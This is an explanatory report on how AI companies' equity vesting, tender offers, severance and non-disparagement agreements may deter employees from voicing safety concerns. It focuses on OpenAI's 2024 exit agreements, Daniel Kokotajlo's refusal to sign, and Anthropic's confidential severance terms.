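# How AI companies respond to internal critics, and whether pay and equity are used to silence safety concerns

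## How pay and contracts can limit what AI staff say

People who build advanced AI systems at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI often learn of a system's dangers before regulators, customers or journalists do, and some object. An internal critic is a current or former employee or contractor who objects to a company's conduct, inside the company or in public. A whistleblower goes further and reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or the press.

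Since 2024, people have disputed whether AI companies use money to keep internal critics quiet. That year Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of company equity that Kokotajlo had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Whether that episode was an exception or a predictable result of how the industry pays people depends on what equity is, when staff can sell it, and what they sign when they join and leave.

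### Salary, equity and the wait for cash

An engineer at an AI company typically receives a salary and a grant of equity, which is a stake in the company's value. The grant may be stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, so the holder gains only if the shares become worth more than that price. It may instead be restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once the employee has met certain conditions, usually a period of service. OpenAI has used both restricted stock units and profit participation units, which are claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a proposed US law from two non-profit groups, including the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

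OpenAI's stock-based pay is large even for a technology company. It was on course to reach about $6 billion in 2025, nearly half the company's projected revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*.

An equity grant vests, meaning that the employee earns it gradually by staying at the company. Start-ups usually add a vesting cliff, a minimum stay before any of the grant vests. Commonly, the first 25% vests after a year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*), so somebody who leaves in month eleven gets nothing. An employee who leaves after the cliff keeps what has vested and normally forfeits the rest.

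Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time new hires must work before receiving their first equity, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish it. It also reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI wanted new hires to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). The company presumably meant ambitious engineering, but the same reasoning applies to dissent, since a newcomer who could lose a quarter of a grant in month eleven has good reason to avoid disagreement until month twelve. Walker thinks the change is unlikely to spread to start-ups in general.

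Vested equity is still not cash. Shares in Meta and Google's parent company trade on a stock exchange, so their staff can sell vested shares at the market price, subject to the usual rules on insider trading. Staff at a private company have no such market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, stated that there had previously been no public market for its main class of stock. Until November 2026, an Anthropic engineer could therefore hold equity valued at over a million dollars and still have trouble raising a house deposit.

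Staff, and sometimes former staff, can sell some of their equity through a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges on terms it sets or negotiates. In OpenAI's offer of late 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Sellers had to hold units issued more than two years earlier, and each could sell up to $10 million worth. If holders offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees would take precedence over former ones, according to Fortune (2024). Even someone who had resigned the month before, for whatever reason, would then have had lower priority than current staff. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a company valuation of $852 billion.

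The other way for staff to cash out is a stock market listing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Its employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity pay, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At $83 a share, the average option carried a gain of about $80 before tax, and the options and other equity together were worth nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars, at a company with some 5,300 employees. Cameron cites an outside estimate that the listing made nearly all of them millionaires.

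Even then, most holders could not sell at once, because most of the shares were under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a time after a listing. Directors, officers, current and former staff, and consultants, but not founders, could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, with the rest released in batches over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). This kind of lock-up is a poor tool for singling out a critic because its restrictions end on set dates rather than person by person.

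So the companies now differ in how far they control their staff's access to cash. SpaceX, which owns xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), listed in June 2026. OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September interview that it would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December, the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

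### What staff sign

Four kinds of legal document recur in disputes between AI companies and their critics, and news stories often confuse them. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. Suppose an engineer leaves a company that is about to release a new model, and the company has not published the fact that the model failed four of its nine internal safety tests.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which staff commonly sign when they join, forbids sharing confidential information. It would forbid the engineer to tell a reporter "the new model failed four of its nine safety tests", but would allow "this company releases its models too fast", because that is an opinion and reveals no secret.

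A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism that rests entirely on public facts. An engineer bound by one could not say "this company releases its models too fast", even if the company's own website supported the claim. This matters for AI safety because much of what departing staff want to say is judgement rather than secret information, such as that the leadership is reckless or that a published safety plan is too weak. A non-disparagement clause forbids nearly all such criticism, most of which an NDA would allow.

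An employee who signs a release of claims gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened. The release would still allow the engineer to tell a newspaper "they dismissed me for raising the test results", but not to sue for compensation over that dismissal. Its effect on speech is indirect but still matters, because lawsuits are one of the few ways a company's internal documents reach the public record.

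These promises usually appear in a severance agreement. The company offers a departing employee money or benefits, often some weeks or months of salary, in return for promises that nearly always include a release of legal claims. Severance does not in itself restrict what the employee can say. An agreement with only a release would permit both of the engineer's remarks about the model, but adding a non-disparagement clause would make the opinion a breach. Some agreements also make their own terms confidential. The employee then cannot even say "I cannot criticise them, because I signed something", so outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee who stays silent is content or bound by contract.

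Companies have ordinary reasons for using these terms. An NDA protects trade secrets from competitors. A release spares the company the cost of defending against legal claims, including meritless ones. A non-disparagement clause guards against bitter accounts that the company could not answer without publicly discussing a former employee's performance. Such terms are common in severance letters outside AI, so their presence in a contract is weak evidence that a company set out to hide a danger.

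The law also limits what the contracts can do, because some reports to the authorities are protected whatever the employee has signed. But employees may still stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are. This is usually called a chilling effect, meaning silence that comes from fear of consequences, whether or not anyone carries out a threat or could. Gitau and colleagues add that an employee who knows the law may still not want to risk a dispute with a rich employer.

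### Six ways money can affect speech

Pay and contracts create at least six financial pressures on a would-be critic. The list below runs roughly from most to least coercive, based on how much worse off the company makes a person for speaking, not on the size of the sum.

In a **clawback of vested equity**, the company takes back, or threatens to take back, equity that an employee has already earned unless the employee stays silent. The threat can appear in the grant documents or in a letter when the employee leaves. The company needs some contractual power to make the threat believable, but it doesn't have to carry it out. Kokotajlo faced this kind of pressure, and Sayidali and colleagues stress that he risked losing millions in vested equity, not just his job.

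**Exclusion from tender offers.** A former employee who is excluded from tender offers keeps the equity but cannot turn it into money. At a private company, this can come close to a clawback in practice. The company doesn't need to make an explicit threat, because everyone knows it chooses who can sell. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this control gives AI companies enormous leverage, including to make staff sign broad NDAs. The company loses this leverage once it has listed and any lock-up has expired.

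**Severance in return for silence** is an offer, and someone who refuses it ends up no worse off than if the company had never made it. That makes it morally different from a clawback, though the difference may feel smaller to someone who has just lost a job and has rent to pay.

**Damages for breach.** Someone who signs a contract restricting what they can say and then speaks may face a claim for compensation or for the return of their severance. Some contracts set a fixed sum for each breach. The pressure depends on the threat of a lawsuit, which the clause alone can create, and a speaker who is sued has to pay legal fees long before any ruling. Damages rank below severance here because they affect only people who have already agreed to a restriction, though a former employee facing a claim of several million dollars might reasonably rank them first.

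**Loss of unvested equity.** An employee who resigns in protest forfeits any unvested equity. The same rule applies to everyone who leaves, so the company does not have to make a threat. Dismissal has the same result, and an employee who suspects that criticism might lead to dismissal can feel pressure even if no manager has said anything. Courts have not settled whether someone dismissed unlawfully can recover this equity. Gitau and colleagues point out that dismissal can also end the right of staff on work visas to stay in the country.

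**The wish to see one's own shares rise.** An employee with most of their savings in one company has a reason to avoid damaging it, and perhaps a reason to find the company's safety arguments convincing, even if nobody threatens them, offers them anything or intends to influence them. This is the hardest of the six to observe, because a person under its influence may sincerely believe there is nothing to report.

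### A worked example

Gitau and colleagues give a median total pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The median comes from self-reported data, so it depends on which employees chose to report. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, a page of self-reported pay updated in April 2026, offers a partial check. It lists one level of engineer at $562,500, including $250,000 in stock (44%), and a more senior level at $746,404, including $426,404 in stock (57%).

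The two sources match so exactly that they may well share their data, in which case the second does little to confirm the first. InterviewPal's page is also imprecise in places. The salary and stock it lists for the lower level add up to $570,000, not $562,500, and it lists Anthropic's workforce as 500. The pay figure is good enough only for illustration.

A hypothetical engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and stays for three years. At the grant-date price, the equity is worth $278,500 a year, or $835,500 in total. If the company's valuation and share price then rise fivefold, that equity is worth about $4.18 million. A plausible severance offer of three months' salary is about $70,000. The original equity grant ran for four years, so one year of it has yet to vest.

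| Pressure | What the engineer stands to lose | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clawback of vested equity | About $4.18 million | Threaten it, with some contractual power to do it |
| Exclusion from tender offers | The chance to sell up to $4.18 million, perhaps for years | Leave the engineer off the list; no spoken threat needed |
| Severance in return for silence | About $70,000 | Make an offer |
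| Damages for breach | Whatever the contract or a court sets, plus legal fees | Sue, or threaten to |
| Loss of unvested equity | About $1.39 million | Nothing if the engineer resigns; otherwise dismiss them |
| Fall in the value of one's own shares | About $418,000 for each 10% fall | Nothing |

This heavily simplified example leaves out tax, the price an option holder must pay for the shares, and dilution, which shrinks each holder's portion when a company issues new shares. It also assumes that the engineer has sold no shares.

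With the assumed fivefold rise, the engineer's vested equity is worth sixty times the severance. With no rise, it would be worth twelve times as much. Actual gains have varied enormously. The average Anthropic option rose from $2.91 to $83, more than 28 times. For somebody who joined at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, the company's value had grown by about a third at the close of the first day's trading, and part of that growth was new money from the offering.

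That ratio is the main reason to consider clawbacks and severance separately when judging a company. An engineer who turns down $70,000 to speak freely makes a sacrifice, but many people on such pay could absorb the loss. Turning down $4.18 million would be much harder, particularly if it is most of what the engineer owns.

The unvested equity in the table, at about $1.39 million, is worth twenty times the severance. Staff forfeit it if they leave, with no misconduct or lawyers involved. This would remain true even if a company removed every non-disparagement clause from its contracts. But an engineer who criticises the company and keeps the job loses none of it, so how much the equity discourages criticism depends on how the company treats staff who speak up.

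Equity can also make employees less dependent on their employer. Once the engineer has sold the vested shares in a tender offer or after a listing, the company can no longer block the sale, and a further fall in the share price doesn't reduce the proceeds. A person with a few million dollars in cash can afford to refuse severance, pay a lawyer and go without a salary for some time.

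## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Former employees gain that independence only if they can keep their equity and find a buyer for it. Until the spring of 2024, OpenAI's contracts gave the company power over both. People who resigned were asked to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI, and they risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the arrangement public on 17 May 2024. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described a lifelong ban on criticism, backed by the possible loss of vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. On 22 May, Vox published a second report based on leaked company documents, along with the key documents: an exit letter, the agreement that went with it, and pages from the contract that governed staff equity. OpenAI's main defence was that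 it had never taken anybody's equity, but the wording of these contracts let it put heavy pressure on people without doing so.

### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI's staff held their equity as units in a holding company called Aestas, on terms set out in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Grants normally vested over four years, with a one-year cliff. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company. If they missed the deadline, Aestas would cancel all their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left, and they would have to return any payouts received after that day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

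A release of claims only waives the right to sue, so an employee who read this clause carefully on joining could reasonably have expected to remain free to speak after signing one. But the contract also required the release to be in a form acceptable to the company, and OpenAI's form contained far more than a release.

OpenAI sent departing employees a document titled "General Release" (OpenAI, 2024). A normal severance agreement offers new money in return for signing, but OpenAI offered only to let employees keep the vested units they had already earned.

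One of those promises, which had no end date, was not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. It had exceptions for court orders and for rights that US labour law does not let workers sign away, such as acting together with colleagues over working conditions, but none for opinions about safety. The engineer in the earlier example, who wanted to say "this company releases its models too fast", would have had to guess whether a private arbitrator in San Francisco would call the remark derogatory, with all of their vested equity depending on the answer.

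Employees also promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, an accountant or tax adviser, and close family, but were liable if any of those people passed the terms on. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. The published wording is slightly narrower, covering only the terms and the settlement amount, but probably few employees would have risked their equity on that difference.

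Former employees who signed could still lose their equity. If OpenAI later proved a breach, it could recover its legal costs and whatever it had given them under the agreement, expressly including equity. On paper, someone who signed in 2024 and criticised the company in 2034 could still have lost all of it.

The equity contract gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but the General Release became void if they didn't sign it within seven days, and they then depended on OpenAI to issue another. Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases. One employee asked for an extra week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox reported, without giving a number, that most former employees gave in.

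The representative in the second case added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law about that claim and quoted one of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Piper also called the practice unusual for Silicon Valley.

### Equity that nobody can sell

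After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI no longer told him that it could cancel his units. It instead sent documents warning that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which meant he could keep the equity but not sell it.

Under the Aestas contract, that would have left holders with almost no way to turn their units into cash. They needed the company's consent to transfer units to anyone, including a private buyer, and its cooperation to borrow against them. The only other option was to sell in a tender offer. Aestas's manager, an OpenAI company with Sam Altman as its chief executive, decided when each offer took place, at what price, and who could take part.

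Excluded holders also could not count on income from the units. The front of the contract carried a warning that the company might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all of its cash. Former staff could not vote to change this and had almost no right to see the accounts.

Two employees might leave OpenAI on the same day, each with units worth $2 million on paper. One signs the exit agreement and sells in the next tender offer. The other refuses, is excluded from the offer, and a year later still owns $2 million of units but cannot turn them into cash. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had clawed back nothing from either. Vox made this point about Altman's public assurances, which at first covered the cancellation of equity but not exclusion from tender offers.

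The excluded holder might eventually have been able to sell their units through a stock market listing or a sale of the company, but neither looked close in June 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described a company with no listing on the horizon and a price too high for most acquirers. Somebody who had to wait might have done well, since OpenAI's valuation rose from just over $80 billion then to $852 billion in August 2026. But a person with a week to decide could not have known that, and could not have used gains on unsold units to pay legal fees in the meantime.

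OpenAI's contract with its unit holders gave the company two more powers that worried former staff. One allowed it to force a former employee to sell their units for cash at fair market value, at any time and for any reason. A former employee bought out in early 2024 would have missed most of a roughly tenfold rise in the company's value.

OpenAI could also remove some holders and cancel their vested units. The published clause allowed this if OpenAI had cause, if it decided in good faith that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, or in two more technical situations. This is narrower than the power Vox described, which covered any employee the company terminates. But if OpenAI had wanted to punish a damaging critic, it could still have tried to use the "materially adverse" ground.

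### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher whose case opened this dispute, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

On the forum LessWrong, a user named simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders should compensate Kokotajlo, and asked how much he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had risked was hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. By refusing to sign, he kept the freedom to give his opinion of OpenAI, but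 he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

Published figures for the equity differ. The New York Times put it at about $1.7 million in June 2024, TIME at about $2 million that September, and Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million in 2026. The most likely explanation is rounding, since $1.7 million becomes $2 million to the nearest million. The units had no market price, so any figure was an estimate based on a recent valuation of the company. The $1.7 million figure is more precise and was published closest to the decision, so it is probably the better one to use. If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's wealth, the family had about $300,000 left.

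Those units would be worth far more now. If their value had risen in line with the company's, $1.7 million would have become roughly $18 million. The true figure must be well below that, because OpenAI has since issued a lot of new equity.

According to early reports, Kokotajlo had given up the money for good, and he seems to have believed that himself. But he left in April, so his 60 days had not run out when OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. The company promised not to cancel vested units whether or not the holder had signed, so under those terms he kept his equity.

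He soon criticized OpenAI in public, which the exit agreement would have forbidden. In June he told the New York Times that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first there", a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and he joined other current and former AI staff in an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, also spoke out before the reversal. He at first announced his departure with only the words "I resigned", but on 17 May, the day of Piper's article, he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had only just left, so he may not have signed anything yet.

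The threat could have been strong even though two people spoke anyway. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of what his family owned, which few people are. Vox's report that most departing employees gave in is better evidence of how the agreement affected everyone else, although some of those who signed may not have been silenced because they had nothing critical to say.

### What Altman and Kwon knew

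OpenAI first responded after Piper's article appeared, when a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy they had understood to be in place. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

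Altman apologised on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said the provision should never have been there and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He also said the team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees who had signed the old agreement to contact him if they were worried. Kwon told employees much the same, and took the blame for how long the provision had lasted.

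Vox then compared these apologies with the signatures on the documents. Altman's signature appears three times on the signature page of the Aestas contract, dated 10 April 2023, because he signed for the manager and on behalf of the members. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the company's vice president of people, signed the exit letter. According to Vox, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the General Release.

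Altman could have signed the cancellation clause without knowing that OpenAI was using vested equity to obtain lifelong silence. The clause is on page 51 of a dense legal contract, which a chief executive might well sign on a lawyer's advice without reading. It also mentions only a release of claims. The non-disparagement promise was in the exit agreement, which Altman did not sign. It is harder to excuse him for not knowing that the company could cancel vested equity at all, since he had signed the contract containing that power thirteen months earlier and was at least responsible for it.

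Kwon's position is more awkward because he signed an exit letter that plainly tells the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The letter is only two pages long, so anyone who read it would have seen that sentence. The published copy shows the year, 2024, but not the date, so Kwon may have signed it before his team noticed the problem. He may also have signed a stack of standard letters without reading them, but that would be a poor defence for the company's general counsel, as the letter identifies him. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the Aestas contract without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not directly answer, and Kwon sent a statement apologising for the distress.

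The other half of the defence, that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, may well be true. None of the former employees quoted by Vox or CNBC described a completed cancellation. But under the contract, the units of anyone who failed to sign "shall be cancelled" after 60 days, with no further decision needed. OpenAI also said that it had left people's equity alone "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If so, the company was declining to apply its own contract while its representatives warned leavers that it might, and leavers had no way of knowing that the threat was empty.

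### The release of 23 May 2024

Five days after Altman's apology, OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, and shared it with current staff. The company acknowledged that it might have told former employees to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units. It promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms, the latter of which restrict former staff from recruiting their old colleagues. A spokesperson said that the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and that it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

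OpenAI released people from non-disparagement with one exception. The release did not apply if "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI had some reason for this, since releasing only the employee would have left the company bound by its own promise not to criticise them.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees. The company did not name the rest. They were probably senior people, since it takes bargaining power to get an employer to promise not to disparage you in return. If so, excluding them matters more than excluding the same number of junior employees, because former executives tend to know the most about a company's decisions and get the most attention when they criticise them. If their agreements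 also had a secrecy clause, they may be unable to tell anyone that they are still restricted.

The memo left former staff under the duty of confidentiality they had accepted on joining, as one would expect. As reported, it also did not mention the promise to keep the exit agreement's terms secret. The General Release could be amended only in writing signed by both sides, but the memo came from OpenAI alone, so it was more a waiver of OpenAI's right to enforce certain terms than an amendment. A court would probably hold the company to that waiver, but a cautious former employee might still have wanted a lawyer's opinion before relying on it.

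The larger gap was that OpenAI's promise not to cancel units did not guarantee that people could sell them. Vox had called on OpenAI to commit to never excluding anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. In late May one former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances", and whether it would force former staff to sell. CNBC (2024) reported on 11 June that he had received no answer. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

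### Who has been able to sell since

OpenAI had already told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell in tender offers "at the same price regardless of where they work", and TechBullion quotes a version that says this was also true whatever they had signed when they left. But in at least two offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million, and former employees typically had to wait months longer to sell. Under those limits, a person with $10 million of units could sell all of them in one offer while still at the company, but would need five offers after leaving, which would take five years at one offer a year.

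In mid-June OpenAI changed the rules, according to a document CNBC obtained. It promised current and former staff the same sales limit. It also stopped excluding former employees who had gone to work for competitors, an exclusion that seems to conflict with the earlier assurance that it did not matter where they worked. OpenAI promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value and to revise its equity documents to reflect this. Current staff kept one advantage, priority when an offer was oversubscribed, which they also had in the later SoftBank sale.

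Later offers seem to have followed these rules and added a minimum length of service. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 sale was open to current and former employees who had worked at OpenAI for at least two years.

| Tender offers | Terms for former employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | Limit of $2 million in at least two offers, against $10 million for current staff; later sale dates; some excluded for joining competitors | CNBC |
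| Late 2024 | Same $10 million limit as current staff, for units at least two years old; lower priority if oversubscribed | Fortune |
| 2025 | Eligible after at least two years at the company | Fortune |
| August 2026 | Able to sell to OpenAI itself, in a purchase of about $7 billion from current and former staff | CTech |

Former staff could also miss donation rounds, in which OpenAI let employees give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. The June 2024 document did not mention these rounds. OpenAI later opened them to former employees with eligible shares, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

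A rule based on length of service applies equally to critics and supporters, so it is much less useful for punishing anyone than a power to choose individuals. It can still leave people unable to sell their shares. In *'I'm just stuck'*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. Ho had about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his net worth, and said he could not sell them until OpenAI had listed and the lock-up had ended. The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, so he may have to wait another year or more. He had vested equity after eight months only because OpenAI had relaxed its one-year vesting cliff.

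Ho's case is also modest evidence that people who leave OpenAI now feel freer to speak. The day after announcing his departure, he posted that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell while they could. The post was bad publicity for a company preparing to go public. It could also have lowered the value of his own holding, and he was starting a business through which he hoped to sell data to those same companies. But a company may tolerate criticism of its valuation more easily than a report of danger.

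The 2023 contract may no longer reflect what OpenAI's staff sign. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's for-profit company was to become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI made its promises of May and June 2024 under the earlier corporate structure. An employee leaving today would need to check the equity documents written since then to see how far those promises still apply. Until its shares are publicly listed, OpenAI also still decides whether to hold a tender offer.

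### The complaint to the SEC

Some insiders pursued the matter after the reversal because they thought the old agreements had been illegal. On 13 July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets and pays rewards to people who report violations. They asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI for breaking a rule against impeding reports to the agency.

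The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements were confidential, and that employees had to give up the rewards Congress had created to encourage reporting. They wanted the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff about their right to report.

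The General Release that Vox had published gives these claims mixed support. Its fifth paragraph said employees could still file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had banned reports to the government, at least in this document. But the same paragraph made employees waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Lawyers could argue over whether this covers an SEC reward, which the agency pays out of penalties it has collected rather than as damages to the employee. An employee reading the release without a lawyer could easily conclude that it does.

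The consent allegation is similar. OpenAI's release forbade employees to disclose proprietary information without written permission from the chief operating officer, and kept in force the confidentiality agreement they had signed on joining. An employee who wanted to take documents to the SEC would have had to find the exception seven paragraphs earlier and be confident that it overrode the ban. If an agency or court ordered employees to speak, they had to notify the human resources department promptly. These terms did not prohibit reporting, but they would have added to the worries of an employee already nervous about it. The complaint also covered other agreements, so the release alone cannot show whether the allegation is true.

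OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. On 22 July, five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman with questions about safety and asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had given the Post the whistleblowers' letter, asked for copies of the company's current agreements.

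Altman responded in a public post the same day. He wrote that in May OpenAI had voided both the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity, a right it had never used. This went further than CNBC's account of the 23 May memo, in which OpenAI promised not to cancel units but did not say it had given up the power to do so. Altman did not mention the exception for mutual clauses.

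The outcome of the SEC complaint is unclear. The agency generally keeps its investigations confidential and does not have to announce when it closes one, so a lack of public action would not mean it had found the agreements lawful.

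## Anthropic's severance terms and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more safety-minded of the two. By its own account, Anthropic never made departing employees choose between their vested equity and the freedom to criticise it, as OpenAI had. But until 2024 it paid some of them to agree not to criticise it and to keep that agreement secret. Jacob Coxon resigned in protest in September 2026, after four months at Anthropic. His departure involved no such agreement, and he forfeited all his equity because none of it had vested.

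### A promise that staff could not mention

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote there in mid-2024 that Anthropic had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and had forbidden them to reveal the agreements. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, confirmed that he had signed one.

Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there and received a cash payment. He had no equity the company could threaten, and he described nothing underhand in how it treated him. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him, but Nanda did not contest the secrecy. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered turning the money down.

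He also published the two clauses. In one, each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, with exceptions for protected disclosures under British employment law and for reporting crimes to the police or breaches to regulators. Nanda could therefore have reported a danger to the authorities, but not published an unflattering opinion. The other clause required both sides to keep the "terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. While it was in force, Nanda could not have fully explained why he never criticised Anthropic.

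Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion that the company had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity", and that nobody had risked losing such equity by criticising it. However, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the US. McCandlish accepted that this conflicted with the company's mission, and said it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, about two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's. He added that anyone who had signed such terms could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise concerns about its safety.

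McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether staff could mention them. Habryka objected that this was demonstrably false, because the agreements he knew of had explicitly banned it. Nanda's text supports Habryka, since it included a duty to hide the agreement's existence, which is hard to call unclear. It doesn't show that McCandlish meant to mislead anyone, and Nanda guessed that he might not have known about agreements like this one. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, only saying that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

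When Nanda asked to be let out, Anthropic released him from both clauses entirely. OpenAI had excluded mutual promises like his from its own release that May. Anthropic's general offer to former staff was narrower than Nanda's release, because McCandlish made an exception only for safety concerns. After his release, Nanda's main criticism was that Anthropic seemed too willing to push AI capabilities forward and had not explained its reasons clearly in public. A cautious former employee might be unsure whether that counts as a safety concern or a complaint about business strategy. To find out, they would have had to email the company's human resources department, which would have revealed that they had something to say.

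### How ordinary the terms were

A start-up founder in the discussion argued that Anthropic had probably just used standard paperwork. The founder had received two template severance letters, one from a leading Silicon Valley investor and one from a leading law firm. Both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, as did the first three templates in a Google search. The founder also cited an estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, that at least 70% of start-ups use each clause, but this is weak evidence because no survey supports it.

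Besides the usual reasons for non-disparagement clauses, the founder pointed out that confidential terms stop the next person to leave from demanding the same payment. The founder was surely right that people should not equate Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's, because an employee who declined Anthropic's terms on leaving would lose perhaps a few weeks' or months' salary, not vested equity.

The defence does less to justify the secrecy. A company that wants to stop leavers comparing payments only needs to keep the amount confidential, and could still let them say that they had promised not to criticise it. The founder thought that a leaver who asked for this exception would probably have got it. Nanda's agreement also went further than the law firm's template, which covered the letter's "terms and contents" but did not expressly cover its existence.

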